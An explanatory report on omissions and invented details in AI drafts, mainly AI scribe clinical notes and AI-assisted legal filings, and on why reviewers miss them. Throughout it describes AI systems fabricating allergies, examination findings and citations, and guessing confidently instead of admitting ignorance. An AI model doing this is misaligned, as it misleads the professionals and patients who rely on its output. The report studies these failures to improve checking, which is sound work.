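# Omissions and Invented Details in AI Drafts: Why Reading Misses Them and What Checking Requires

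## What AI drafts are, how they are reviewed, and the two errors at issue

An AI draft is a text that an AI system writes for a professional to review and sign. Doctors sign notes that software wrote from a recording of the consultation, and lawyers file briefs that began as chatbot output. The practice has spread quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, cites a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged roughly 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026.

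Every such draft has a *source*, which is the consultation, record, transcript, contract or legal authority it should reflect. Two kinds of error are hard to find by reading the draft alone: important facts it leaves out and invented details that look true. Finding them takes a *source comparison*, which means checking the draft with the source open.

### Four kinds of draft and their sources

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a microphone captures the sound, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Each step uses only the previous step's output, so if the transcript attributes the doctor's question to the patient, the note may present it as something the patient reported.

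The source of a clinical note is the consultation, which the doctor attended. The recording and transcript are not kept for long. UCSF Health, a San Francisco hospital system, deletes recordings within 30 days. According to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores files from its scribe, Dragon Copilot, for up to 90 days. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, point out that no common standard governs what vendors keep, and that if the audio is deleted at once, nobody can check the transcript later. The doctor reviewing the note therefore has their memory of the consultation and, for a few weeks or months, a recording or transcript if the product displays them.

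A summary of a long record condenses existing written material, such as a hospital chart, a deposition or the transcript of an asylum interview. The reviewer can normally open the source, but its length makes checking difficult. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital stays whose notes ran to 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. Health systems already use tools that summarize such charts, including Stanford's ChatEHR and one built into Epic's records software. A reviewer who did not treat the patient may never have read most of the chart, and in that case cannot check the summary from memory either.

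In a contract analysis, the system reads an agreement and reports its terms, such as whether one party may terminate if the other is sold, or what cap the contract puts on liability. The source is the contract with its schedules and amendments, and the lawyer normally has all of it. But the lawyer can't confirm an answer of "there is no such clause" from any single passage, because it is a claim about every page.

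A court filing rests on the evidence in the case, which the lawyer has, and on cited statutes and earlier decisions, which the lawyer must look up in a legal database. The AI system may never have consulted those decisions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that public chatbots do not take their answers from authoritative databases.

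### How a language model comes to omit and to invent

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To write a clinical note, it computes what is likely to come next, given the transcript, the formatting instructions and the words already in the note. It adds one likely word or part of a word, then repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary calls the result "the most likely combination of words", which may not be the most accurate one.

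Nothing in that loop forces the model to account for what it leaves out. Some facts never reach the model. Kuhn lists findings that the doctor observed but did not say aloud, gestures, and remarks that two people made at the same time. The model has to select from the facts that do reach it, and according to *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), it is unclear what notion of importance governs the selection. *ARC* (2025), a study of long-document summaries, cites earlier findings that models favour the beginning and end of a text over its middle, and that their selections match human judgments of importance only weakly. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that when a model summarizes several documents together, the first ones have a disproportionate influence. The model writes fluent sentences from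 the facts it selected, so the draft has no visible gap where a fact is missing.

Invented details have a different explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model fits the statistical patterns of its training text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, doesn't predict their birthday. The paper derives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

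Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. However, the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so optimizing for test scores favours guessing. It also favours a specific guess such as "September 30", even when "sometime in autumn" would be the honest answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a year and a different, plausible title, but all three titles were wrong.

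This account fits a legal citation that a model writes from memory better than it fits a clinical note. A scribe works from a transcript, which leaves less to guess. But transcripts have holes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, where the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, a note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. (The scribes had no patient record to draw on. A product with access to one would have less reason to invent a name.)

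A model generates true and invented details by the same procedure, so they share grammar, tone and precision. An invented case citation has parties, a court and a year, like a real one.

### What counts as an omission or a fabrication

An *omission* is something important in the source that the draft leaves out. For example, a patient says she stopped taking her blood thinner last week, but this is missing from the note. A *fabrication* is a statement, quotation or citation in the draft that has no basis in the source or refers to nothing real. For example, the note records that the patient quit smoking in 2019, although nobody spoke about smoking.

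The word "important" is essential to the definition of omission, because a summary is meant to leave things out. When Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare hospital notes with clinicians' summaries of them, 63.5% of the source sentences had no counterpart in the summary, and only 5.9% appeared there directly. The rest were reflected indirectly. They therefore count content as omitted only if it is salient, meaning that a clinician would probably have included it, and the draft does not cover it.

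Which details are important enough to count as omissions is open to dispute. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their study of the three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two AI models grade the same details for importance without a rubric. The grades agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.66. Anyone who counts omissions needs a standard for importance, preferably written down before counting starts.

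A misstatement, unlike a fabrication, gets wrong a fact that the source contains. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues ran, the doctor specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", half the dose. Some errors belong to more than one category. Another note recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine, omitting a real treatment and adding a false one. Many studies use "hallucination" to mean fabrication, but the word often has a broader meaning. The judiciary's guidance also applies it to misleading accounts of the law and to factual errors in general.

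### The support check and the coverage check

A source comparison can run in either direction. A *support check* goes from draft to source and asks, of each statement in the draft, whether the source bears it out. A *coverage check* goes from source to draft and asks, of each important fact in the source, whether it appears in the draft. Here is an invented consultation of five lines, with the draft that a scribe might make of it:

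| Line | Consultation | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest tightness on stairs for two weeks | Two weeks of chest tightness on stairs |
| 2 | No pain at rest | No pain at rest |
| 3 | Takes ramipril 5 mg every morning | Ramipril 5 mg every morning |
| 4 | Penicillin once gave her a severe rash | Father had a heart attack at 52 |
| 5 | Doctor will arrange a heart tracing this week | Heart tracing to follow this week |

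In a support check, a reviewer compares each statement in the draft with the consultation. Four statements hold up, but the father's heart attack has no basis in the consultation, so the reviewer identifies it as a fabrication. The reviewer doesn't discover the missing penicillin reaction, because nothing in the draft refers to it. In a coverage check, a reviewer looks for each fact from the consultation in the draft and finds that the penicillin reaction is missing. This check doesn't catch the fabrication, because the father's heart attack isn't among the facts being looked up. After a support check alone, with every correction made, the doctor would sign a note in which every sentence was true but the allergy was missing. If the draft had given the ramipril dose as 50 mg, either check would have caught the misstatement.

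Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves "no output span to inspect". This also makes a coverage check more work than a support check, because the draft doesn't supply the list of things to verify and someone has to make it by going through the source and deciding which facts matter. The procedure that Fox and colleagues tested starts with a list of the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks the note for each one.

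The list of expected items for a court filing has no natural end, because it includes law that the draft should have cited but did not. Williams argues that the only way to find a missing authority or material fact is to redo the tool's work, and that reviewing the output cannot suffice even in principle. That seems right for legal research, but it is too strong for a short transcript or a single contract, where a reviewer can go through the source with a list of expected items without writing a draft.

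### Recall, precision and false alarms

Checks make mistakes too, whether a person or a program carries them out. Suppose that a draft contains 200 statements, of which 20 are wrong, and that a support check flags 24:

| | Wrong statements | Correct statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 171 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a check finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of its warnings that are real errors, here 15 of 24, or 62.5%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, more than a third of the warnings in this example are false, because correct statements far outnumber wrong ones. Recall alone can mislead even more, since a check that flags every statement finds every error.

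A coverage check counts facts in the source rather than statements, and some studies count whole notes. Calculating recall also requires knowing the total number of errors, which nobody knows in daily practice. Researchers often get round this by planting the errors themselves. Fox and colleagues, for instance, removed named facts from notes they had already verified against the transcript.

### What a signature means

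Usually, the AI system writes a draft, and a professional reads, edits and signs it. The signer is then responsible for it. Kuhn says that clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, however the text was produced. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they are personally responsible for material in their name and must always read the underlying documents.

Williams describes two texts on verification for American lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task, and less is needed where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for reliance. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under that rule, a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed an AI-assisted filing and made sure that it contains no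 fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A filing that left out the controlling precedent could satisfy that requirement. Williams also notes that a lawyer who certifies a filing accepts personal responsibility for it, whatever the tool produced, but does not assert that relying on the tool was right. A later reader can tell from the signature alone who is responsible for the document, but not whether that person opened the source.

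NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* goes further, requiring users to check the scribe's output every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and to sign off the summary as "accurate and adequate for its purposes". The support check tests accuracy and the coverage check tests most of adequacy, although the guidance does not draw that distinction. After the sign-off, the organization may delete the recording and the transcript, leaving no means of testing whether the sign-off was right.

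## What a reviewer can and cannot find by reading the draft alone

The quickest way to review a draft is to read it through and correct whatever looks wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, measured how much doctors miss when they review this way. The study was small, but the participants were practising physicians, and the researchers had already identified the errors in the drafts.

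### Twenty physicians and four flawed replies

The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician saw 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Fourteen of the drafts were sound and four contained a significant error.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The first two errors are factual. The other two fit the study's second category, which epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages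 but may introduce critical errors* (2025) calls "potentially harmful omissions".

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four flawed drafts. Only five flagged the error in the ketoacidosis case, which implies that about 13 missed each of the other three errors. Nineteen physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it, and one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, many others edited the draft but left the error in, so edits are poor evidence that someone checked a draft.

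Afterwards, 19 of the 20 said the drafts were helpful, 18 trustworthy, 15 safe to use and 14 accurate.

The figures are rough because the study had so few physicians. With 13 misses in 20, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing unaided. Physicians may also behave differently in real wards and clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent.

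However, Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports results similar to Biro's. GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 simulated cases involving cancer patients, and 7.7% of the drafts would have posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The model's medical facts were mostly right. Its errors were more often in judging urgency, as in Biro's two omissions. Replies that doctors wrote with the draft's help also differed in content from those they wrote on their own, which suggests they had adopted some of the draft's reasoning.

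Most of the physicians in Biro's study missed the errors, even though they had the patient's message as well as the draft. The message included the symptoms that should have prompted a warning, and the physicians could check the misspelled drug and the old vaccine advice against their own medical knowledge.

### Why a wrong detail goes unnoticed

People often overlook errors they have the knowledge to correct. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked participants, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants gave answers like this 52.3% of the time across four such questions, even though Erickson and Mattson had warned them that some questions might be unanswerable. A true-or-false version that began with the name "Moses" lowered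 the rate to 26.5%. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, the error disappeared.

The usual explanation is partial matching. A reader compares some parts of a sentence with memory and moves on once enough of them fit. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so Moses fits well enough in Noah's place, but Nixon doesn't.

Inattention explains only part of why reviewers miss these errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and offered "can't say" as an option with each. The students still answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, but this reduced the illusion only slightly. The sums were tiny compared with a malpractice claim, but the result is evidence against the idea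 that reviewers would catch these errors if they cared more.

AI drafts are prone to this kind of substitution because a language model chooses words that fit their context, so a wrong word is usually a related one. The AI scribe that changed the skin cream Cetraben to cetirizine replaced one plausible treatment for itchy skin with another. A reviewer is more likely to overlook that error than an unrelated word.

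Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Memory and the Moses illusion* varied how many of the questions were distorted and found that participants caught more of the errors when errors were common. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians in their study similarly paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more accurate drafting tool loses part of its benefit, because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

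### Why an absence goes unnoticed

An omission, unlike a substituted word, gives the reader nothing to compare with memory. Animals and people are also slow to learn from what is missing, a tendency called the *feature-positive effect*. Around 1970 Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that were identical except for one small mark. The birds learned readily when the marked display meant food, but most failed when the unmarked display did, although the mark was just as informative. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980), in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*, found the same asymmetry in people who had to work out which patterns counted as "good". Far fewer discovered the rule when the good pattern was the one that lacked a symbol.

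Consumer researchers, including Sanbonmatsu and Kardes, study a related habit called *omission neglect*. People who read a short, favourable description of a product tend to judge it almost as firmly as if the description were complete. They become more cautious if something draws their attention to the gaps, such as a fuller description of a rival product. Deciding which features matter before reading also helps.

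Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured how poorly people notice that a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can fail. Participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each branch would be the cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants assigned 7.8% of failures to that last branch.

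Other participants saw a pruned tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those three branches had accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree, so the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%. It rose only to 14%, because participants mostly assigned the missing share to the branches they could see. When the pruned tree instead left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, the estimate should have risen to 61.1%, but participants gave 22.7%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

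Estimating why cars fail is very different from reviewing a clinical note. But the tree had a branch labelled for causes it left out, and participants still fell far short of accounting for them. A note with a heading for every topic and a sentence under each has no similar label to prompt a reviewer to think about what is missing.

### How fluency affects judged truth

Psychologists use *fluency* to mean how easily a person takes in a text. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy ones true more often.

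Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, applied the idea to the Moses question. When the question appeared in clear black type, 15 of 17 students answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 when it appeared in a grey script font. But the grey font also reduced correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland from 88% to 53%. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what had swallowed Joshua, when the biblical figure was Jonah. When the type was clear, 47% answered "whale" or "fish", compared with 23% when it was hard to read.

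These are small samples, and a related finding has failed to replicate. An earlier experiment had suggested that people solve counterintuitive maths problems better in a hard-to-read font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on solution rates. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a large multi-laboratory study of logic problems found a standardized effect of −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original. Printing AI drafts in a hard-to-read font is therefore not a safeguard.

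Human writers are often vaguer when they are unsure, but a language model need not be. If good prose makes a reader trust a draft more, the reader will trust its inventions more as well as its facts. This is a problem even if the effect is small. Sarah Preum, who studied AI replies to patients at Dartmouth, says that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026).

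### What a sentence that reads well proves

Bayes' rule shows what equal fluency does to the probability of an error. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a statement is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the statement is right. Multiplying the earlier odds of an error by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds of error after reading = odds of error before reading × P(reads well, if wrong) / P(reads well, if right)

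In the earlier example, 20 of the draft's 200 statements are wrong, so the odds that any one statement is wrong are 1 to 9. If 95% of the wrong statements and 95% of the right ones read well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The reader accepts 19 wrong statements and 171 right ones, so 10% of the accepted statements are wrong, the same error rate as before. The reader may well feel more confident in the draft, but reading it has given no grounds for that.

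In practice, reading usually does a little better than that. Suppose the reader flags 30% of the wrong statements, roughly the rate at which physicians in Biro's study caught errors, and 5% of the right ones. The table compares this with the support check from the earlier example, which found 75% of the errors with the same 5% false alarm rate.

| Review | Wrong statements that pass | Right statements that pass | Error rate among those that pass |
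|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Reading, likelihood ratio of 1 | 19 | 171 | 10% |
| Reading that catches 30% of errors | 14 | 171 | 7.6% |
| Support check that catches 75% of errors | 5 | 171 | 2.8% |

Anyone who learned to review on human drafts will find a likelihood ratio of 1 hard to accept, because precise detail from a person is real evidence. Suppose a junior lawyer who has found a case gives its full citation 90% of the time, and one who has found nothing invents a full citation 1% of the time. A full citation then multiplies the odds that the case exists by 90. A chatbot writing from memory might supply a full citation 90% of the time whether or not the case exists, so its full citation leaves those odds unchanged.

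The argument also applies to omissions. If one note in four lacks an important fact, and incomplete notes read as smoothly as complete ones, then a note that reads smoothly still has a one in four chance of lacking one.

### Errors that reading does catch

A reviewer can catch an error by reading the draft alone when it conflicts with something else in the draft or with something the reviewer already knows. For example, a note might describe an injury to the left knee and order an X-ray of the right. A draft might also describe something the reviewer knows is impossible. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes they tested had written up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A reviewer who knows the consultation was by phone can reject those findings without opening the transcript.

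Reviewers can catch other errors using professional knowledge. MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts, tests this fairly directly because it supplies no source to compare with. Each text is either correct or contains one wrong statement. Fox and colleagues report that two physicians who judged whether texts in one part of the collection contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time. That is much better than the physicians in Biro's study did, although the scores aren't strictly comparable, since MEDEC's also count correct texts that the physicians rightly passed. The MEDEC physicians' only task was also to find errors, while Biro's were answering mail.

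A reviewer can use medical knowledge to spot a treatment that doesn't suit the diagnosis, but not an aspirin allergy that the scribe invented, because plenty of patients have one. Nor can the reviewer tell which of two equally suitable antibiotics the doctor prescribed. An experienced reviewer is therefore good at removing absurd errors from a draft, but the errors that remain look right even to an expert.

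### Are omissions undetectable in principle?

Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions, even in principle, because they differ from errors of commission. A lawyer can look up an invented citation or a misquoted source, but nothing in the text points to a missing authority. Later in the same paper, he says only that a reviewer will struggle to detect an omission.

Suppose two consultations are identical except that in one the patient mentions a reaction to penicillin. If the AI scribe leaves the reaction out, both consultations can produce the same note, word for word. A reviewer who has only the note cannot tell which consultation it came from, however carefully they read.

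But the same proof works for fabrications. A patient might say in one consultation that her father had a heart attack, and not say so in another. If the scribe invents the heart attack in the second, the two notes can again be identical. So a reviewer can't tell from the note alone whether something was omitted or invented, and Williams's distinction is really about how easy each error is to check against the source afterwards.

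The proof also assumes that the omission leaves no trace in the draft and that the reader knows nothing beyond it. Often one of these assumptions is false. Clinical notes repeat themselves: when Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in their verified notes, 32% of them appeared in more than one place. The researchers then tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 55 of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A leftover trace can give an omission away, for instance when the diagnosis relies on an examination finding that the examination section doesn't contain. (These were deletions from complete notes. A scribe that never picked up the fact in the first place would probably leave fewer traces.)

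People notice some gaps of this sort. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text itself. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice that one section is missing a fact that another section still contains.

The other assumption, that the reader knows nothing beyond the draft, fails in Williams's own example. He cites a New York judge who named the neglect of controlling appellate decisions as a major problem in AI-generated filings. The judge could presumably see the problem because judges know which decisions should be there. A doctor who expects every note to mention allergies will also notice when the heading is missing. But this kind of expectation only reveals missing categories. If the patient has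 two allergies and the note lists one, the allergy section looks normal.

Biro's results offer partial evidence against Williams. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each, when they should have caught almost no omissions if omissions were invisible. Software judges, by contrast, are much worse at omissions. The physician comparison is weak because it rests on two errors of each type and could easily have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. The physicians also had the patient's message, so they were not relying on the draft alone. Their results do suggest that having the source available is different from comparing the draft with it. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, even clinicians who reviewed notes with the source document alongside found only 50.4% of the omissions.

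Unlike Biro's physicians, a doctor who took part in the consultation can informally check the note against their memory of it. Memory should help more with fabrications than with omissions, because recognizing is easier than recalling. A line about the father's heart attack prompts the doctor to ask whether the patient said that, but nothing in the note prompts the doctor to remember the missing penicillin reaction.

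Reading the draft can also interfere with the doctor's memory. The experiment that varied the number of distorted questions also found that failing to notice an error harmed participants' later memory. The doctor would therefore be safer listing the few facts the draft must include before opening it, as the work on omission neglect also recommends. This takes a minute at the end of a consultation. A lawyer reviewing a summary of a deposition that someone else attended can't make the list from memory and has to get it from the transcript.

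## How many errors to expect in a clinical note, and why published rates differ

Published error rates vary so widely that they give a doctor checking an AI scribe's note little idea how many errors to expect. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for researchers who study AI summaries in medicine, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The scribes differ, but much of the variation comes from which errors researchers look for, how strict they are, and whether they divide by the number of notes or the number of sentences.

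### The census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues published the most detailed count of errors in August 2026. They used 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote, for a total of 142 consultations. One of the three AI scribes wrote each note in two formats, so together they produced 565 notes.

A language model compared each note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for any other kind. The model flagged 13,678 suspected errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. After this step 618 remained, about one in ten of the 5,898.

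Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified error. Some of the 618 findings are the same error found in two searches. Depending on how one groups them, there are about 265 to 530 distinct errors, or 1.5 to 3 per affected note.

The 31.3% rate is an average across a mix of sources that the researchers chose. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American visits and below 20% for the written scenarios. The average also counts identities and dates that the scribes invented because they had no patient record to take them from. Without those, it falls to 24.8%.

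Six groups of findings were the largest:

| Part of the note | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Name and sex | 93 | 34 | A patient who gave his name as John Smith became a woman |
| Working diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice |
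| Dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Physical examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced examination findings |
| Tests and treatment | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appeared as done |

All the missing diagnoses came from one product, so they probably reflect its note format. The invented examinations came from the other two. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. The scribe had presented the patient's own account as a doctor's observation, which a later reader would give more weight. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of their other consultations took place by telephone, so they can't say how often this happens.

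The models did most of the verification, but two doctors checked samples. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had mixed in 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the doctors thought all 13 were real too. Either the models were too strict or doctors tend to accept an error once someone points it out, and the samples can't show which.

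### How the instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on telling the models to refute suspected errors. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, and had one of the two models review every suspicion again with the same transcripts and settings but a different instruction. In the census, the model had been told to refute a suspicion if that was at all defensible, and to refute it when in doubt. The new instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

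The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, including all those it had confirmed under the strict one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

The choice of model also affected the error rate. The second company's model, working alone under the same strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes, so the reported rate of one note in three could easily have been more than half.

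Fox and colleagues consider neither standard the correct one. The strict count estimates how many notes contain an error that is hard to dispute, while the lenient count is closer to how many notes a careful reviewer would change. The doctors' verdicts on the 13 refuted suspicions suggest that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient one, at least for errors that matter.

Strictness also changes which errors appear most common. The census kept 32.2% of suspected dose and measurement errors, which are easy to check against the transcript, and 24.6% of suspected fabrications. It kept only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because an omission is an error only if the missing fact was important. Of 40 rejected omissions re-read in another pass, 26 had been rejected because the fact was immaterial or not required in such a note, and 10 because it appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions therefore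 make up only 23.1% of the census's findings, a much smaller share than in other studies.

Fox and colleagues cite studies by two vendors that show similar effects. In one, treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

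### Doctors rating their own notes

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors rate the AI drafts from their own visits. The doctors were 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California who volunteered to try a scribe in the summer of 2024. They rated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the visit, and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had included something from the conversation that didn't belong or had attributed it to the wrong person. About two thirds of the notes had no problem that the doctors considered a risk.

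The doctors also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were more often serious. Of the 41 hallucinations, 9 scored 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. Altogether 19 notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that serious. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Another wrongly listed the patient as continuing the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

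The 18% from UC Davis is close to the census's 15.4% of notes with a verified omission, and these are the only figures from the two studies that count the same thing. Their agreement is limited confirmation, because both are probably too low. The UC Davis doctors relied on memory, which is poor at supplying missing facts, and the census rejected most suspected omissions.

The vendor also supplied editing figures for 960 of the pilot's notes. Doctors left 14.9% of the notes untouched. They changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Since they all used the same product, the amount of editing must depend heavily on the doctor's habits and specialty, so it is a poor substitute for an error count.

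### Simulated visits and sentence counts

Omissions account for most of the errors in studies that score notes against a list of what they should contain. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribes and scored each note this way. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The rate of missing or wrong facts was 46.1% for the one free product and 17% to 23% for the four commercial ones. Notes contained an average of three errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

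*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) had earlier evaluated a general chatbot on the same visits. The chatbot averaged 23.6 errors per case, 86.3% of them omissions, compared with 16.4 errors per case in Anderson's test.

Biro's group, whose study of patient messages found that physicians missed most planted errors, also tested two AI scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025). Medical residents read aloud scripts adapted from real visits, then reviewed the notes the scribes drafted and found errors in 31 of 44 (70%). Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Both products were tested the same way, so the gap probably reflects a difference between them, although each percentage is based on fewer than 70 errors.

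The 1.47% at the bottom of the published range comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Fifty doctors compared 450 notes with their transcripts sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged that the notes had omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Both percentages look tiny because the denominators are so large. Dividing by notes instead gives:

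- hallucinated sentences: 191 / 450 ≈ 0.4 per note
- omitted sentences: 1,712 / 450 ≈ 3.8 per note
- omitted sentences that could change diagnosis or treatment: 286 / 450 ≈ 0.6 per note

Omissions account for 90% of the sentences with errors, so the same data can be reported as "3% omissions" or "90% omissions". The figures also average over 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. In one, the system extracted facts from the transcript before writing the notes, and its 25 notes had 25 major hallucinations. A different setup had four in the same number of notes.

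### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the 20 vendors that won approval:

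- Nine scribes fabricated information. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", which nobody had discussed.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

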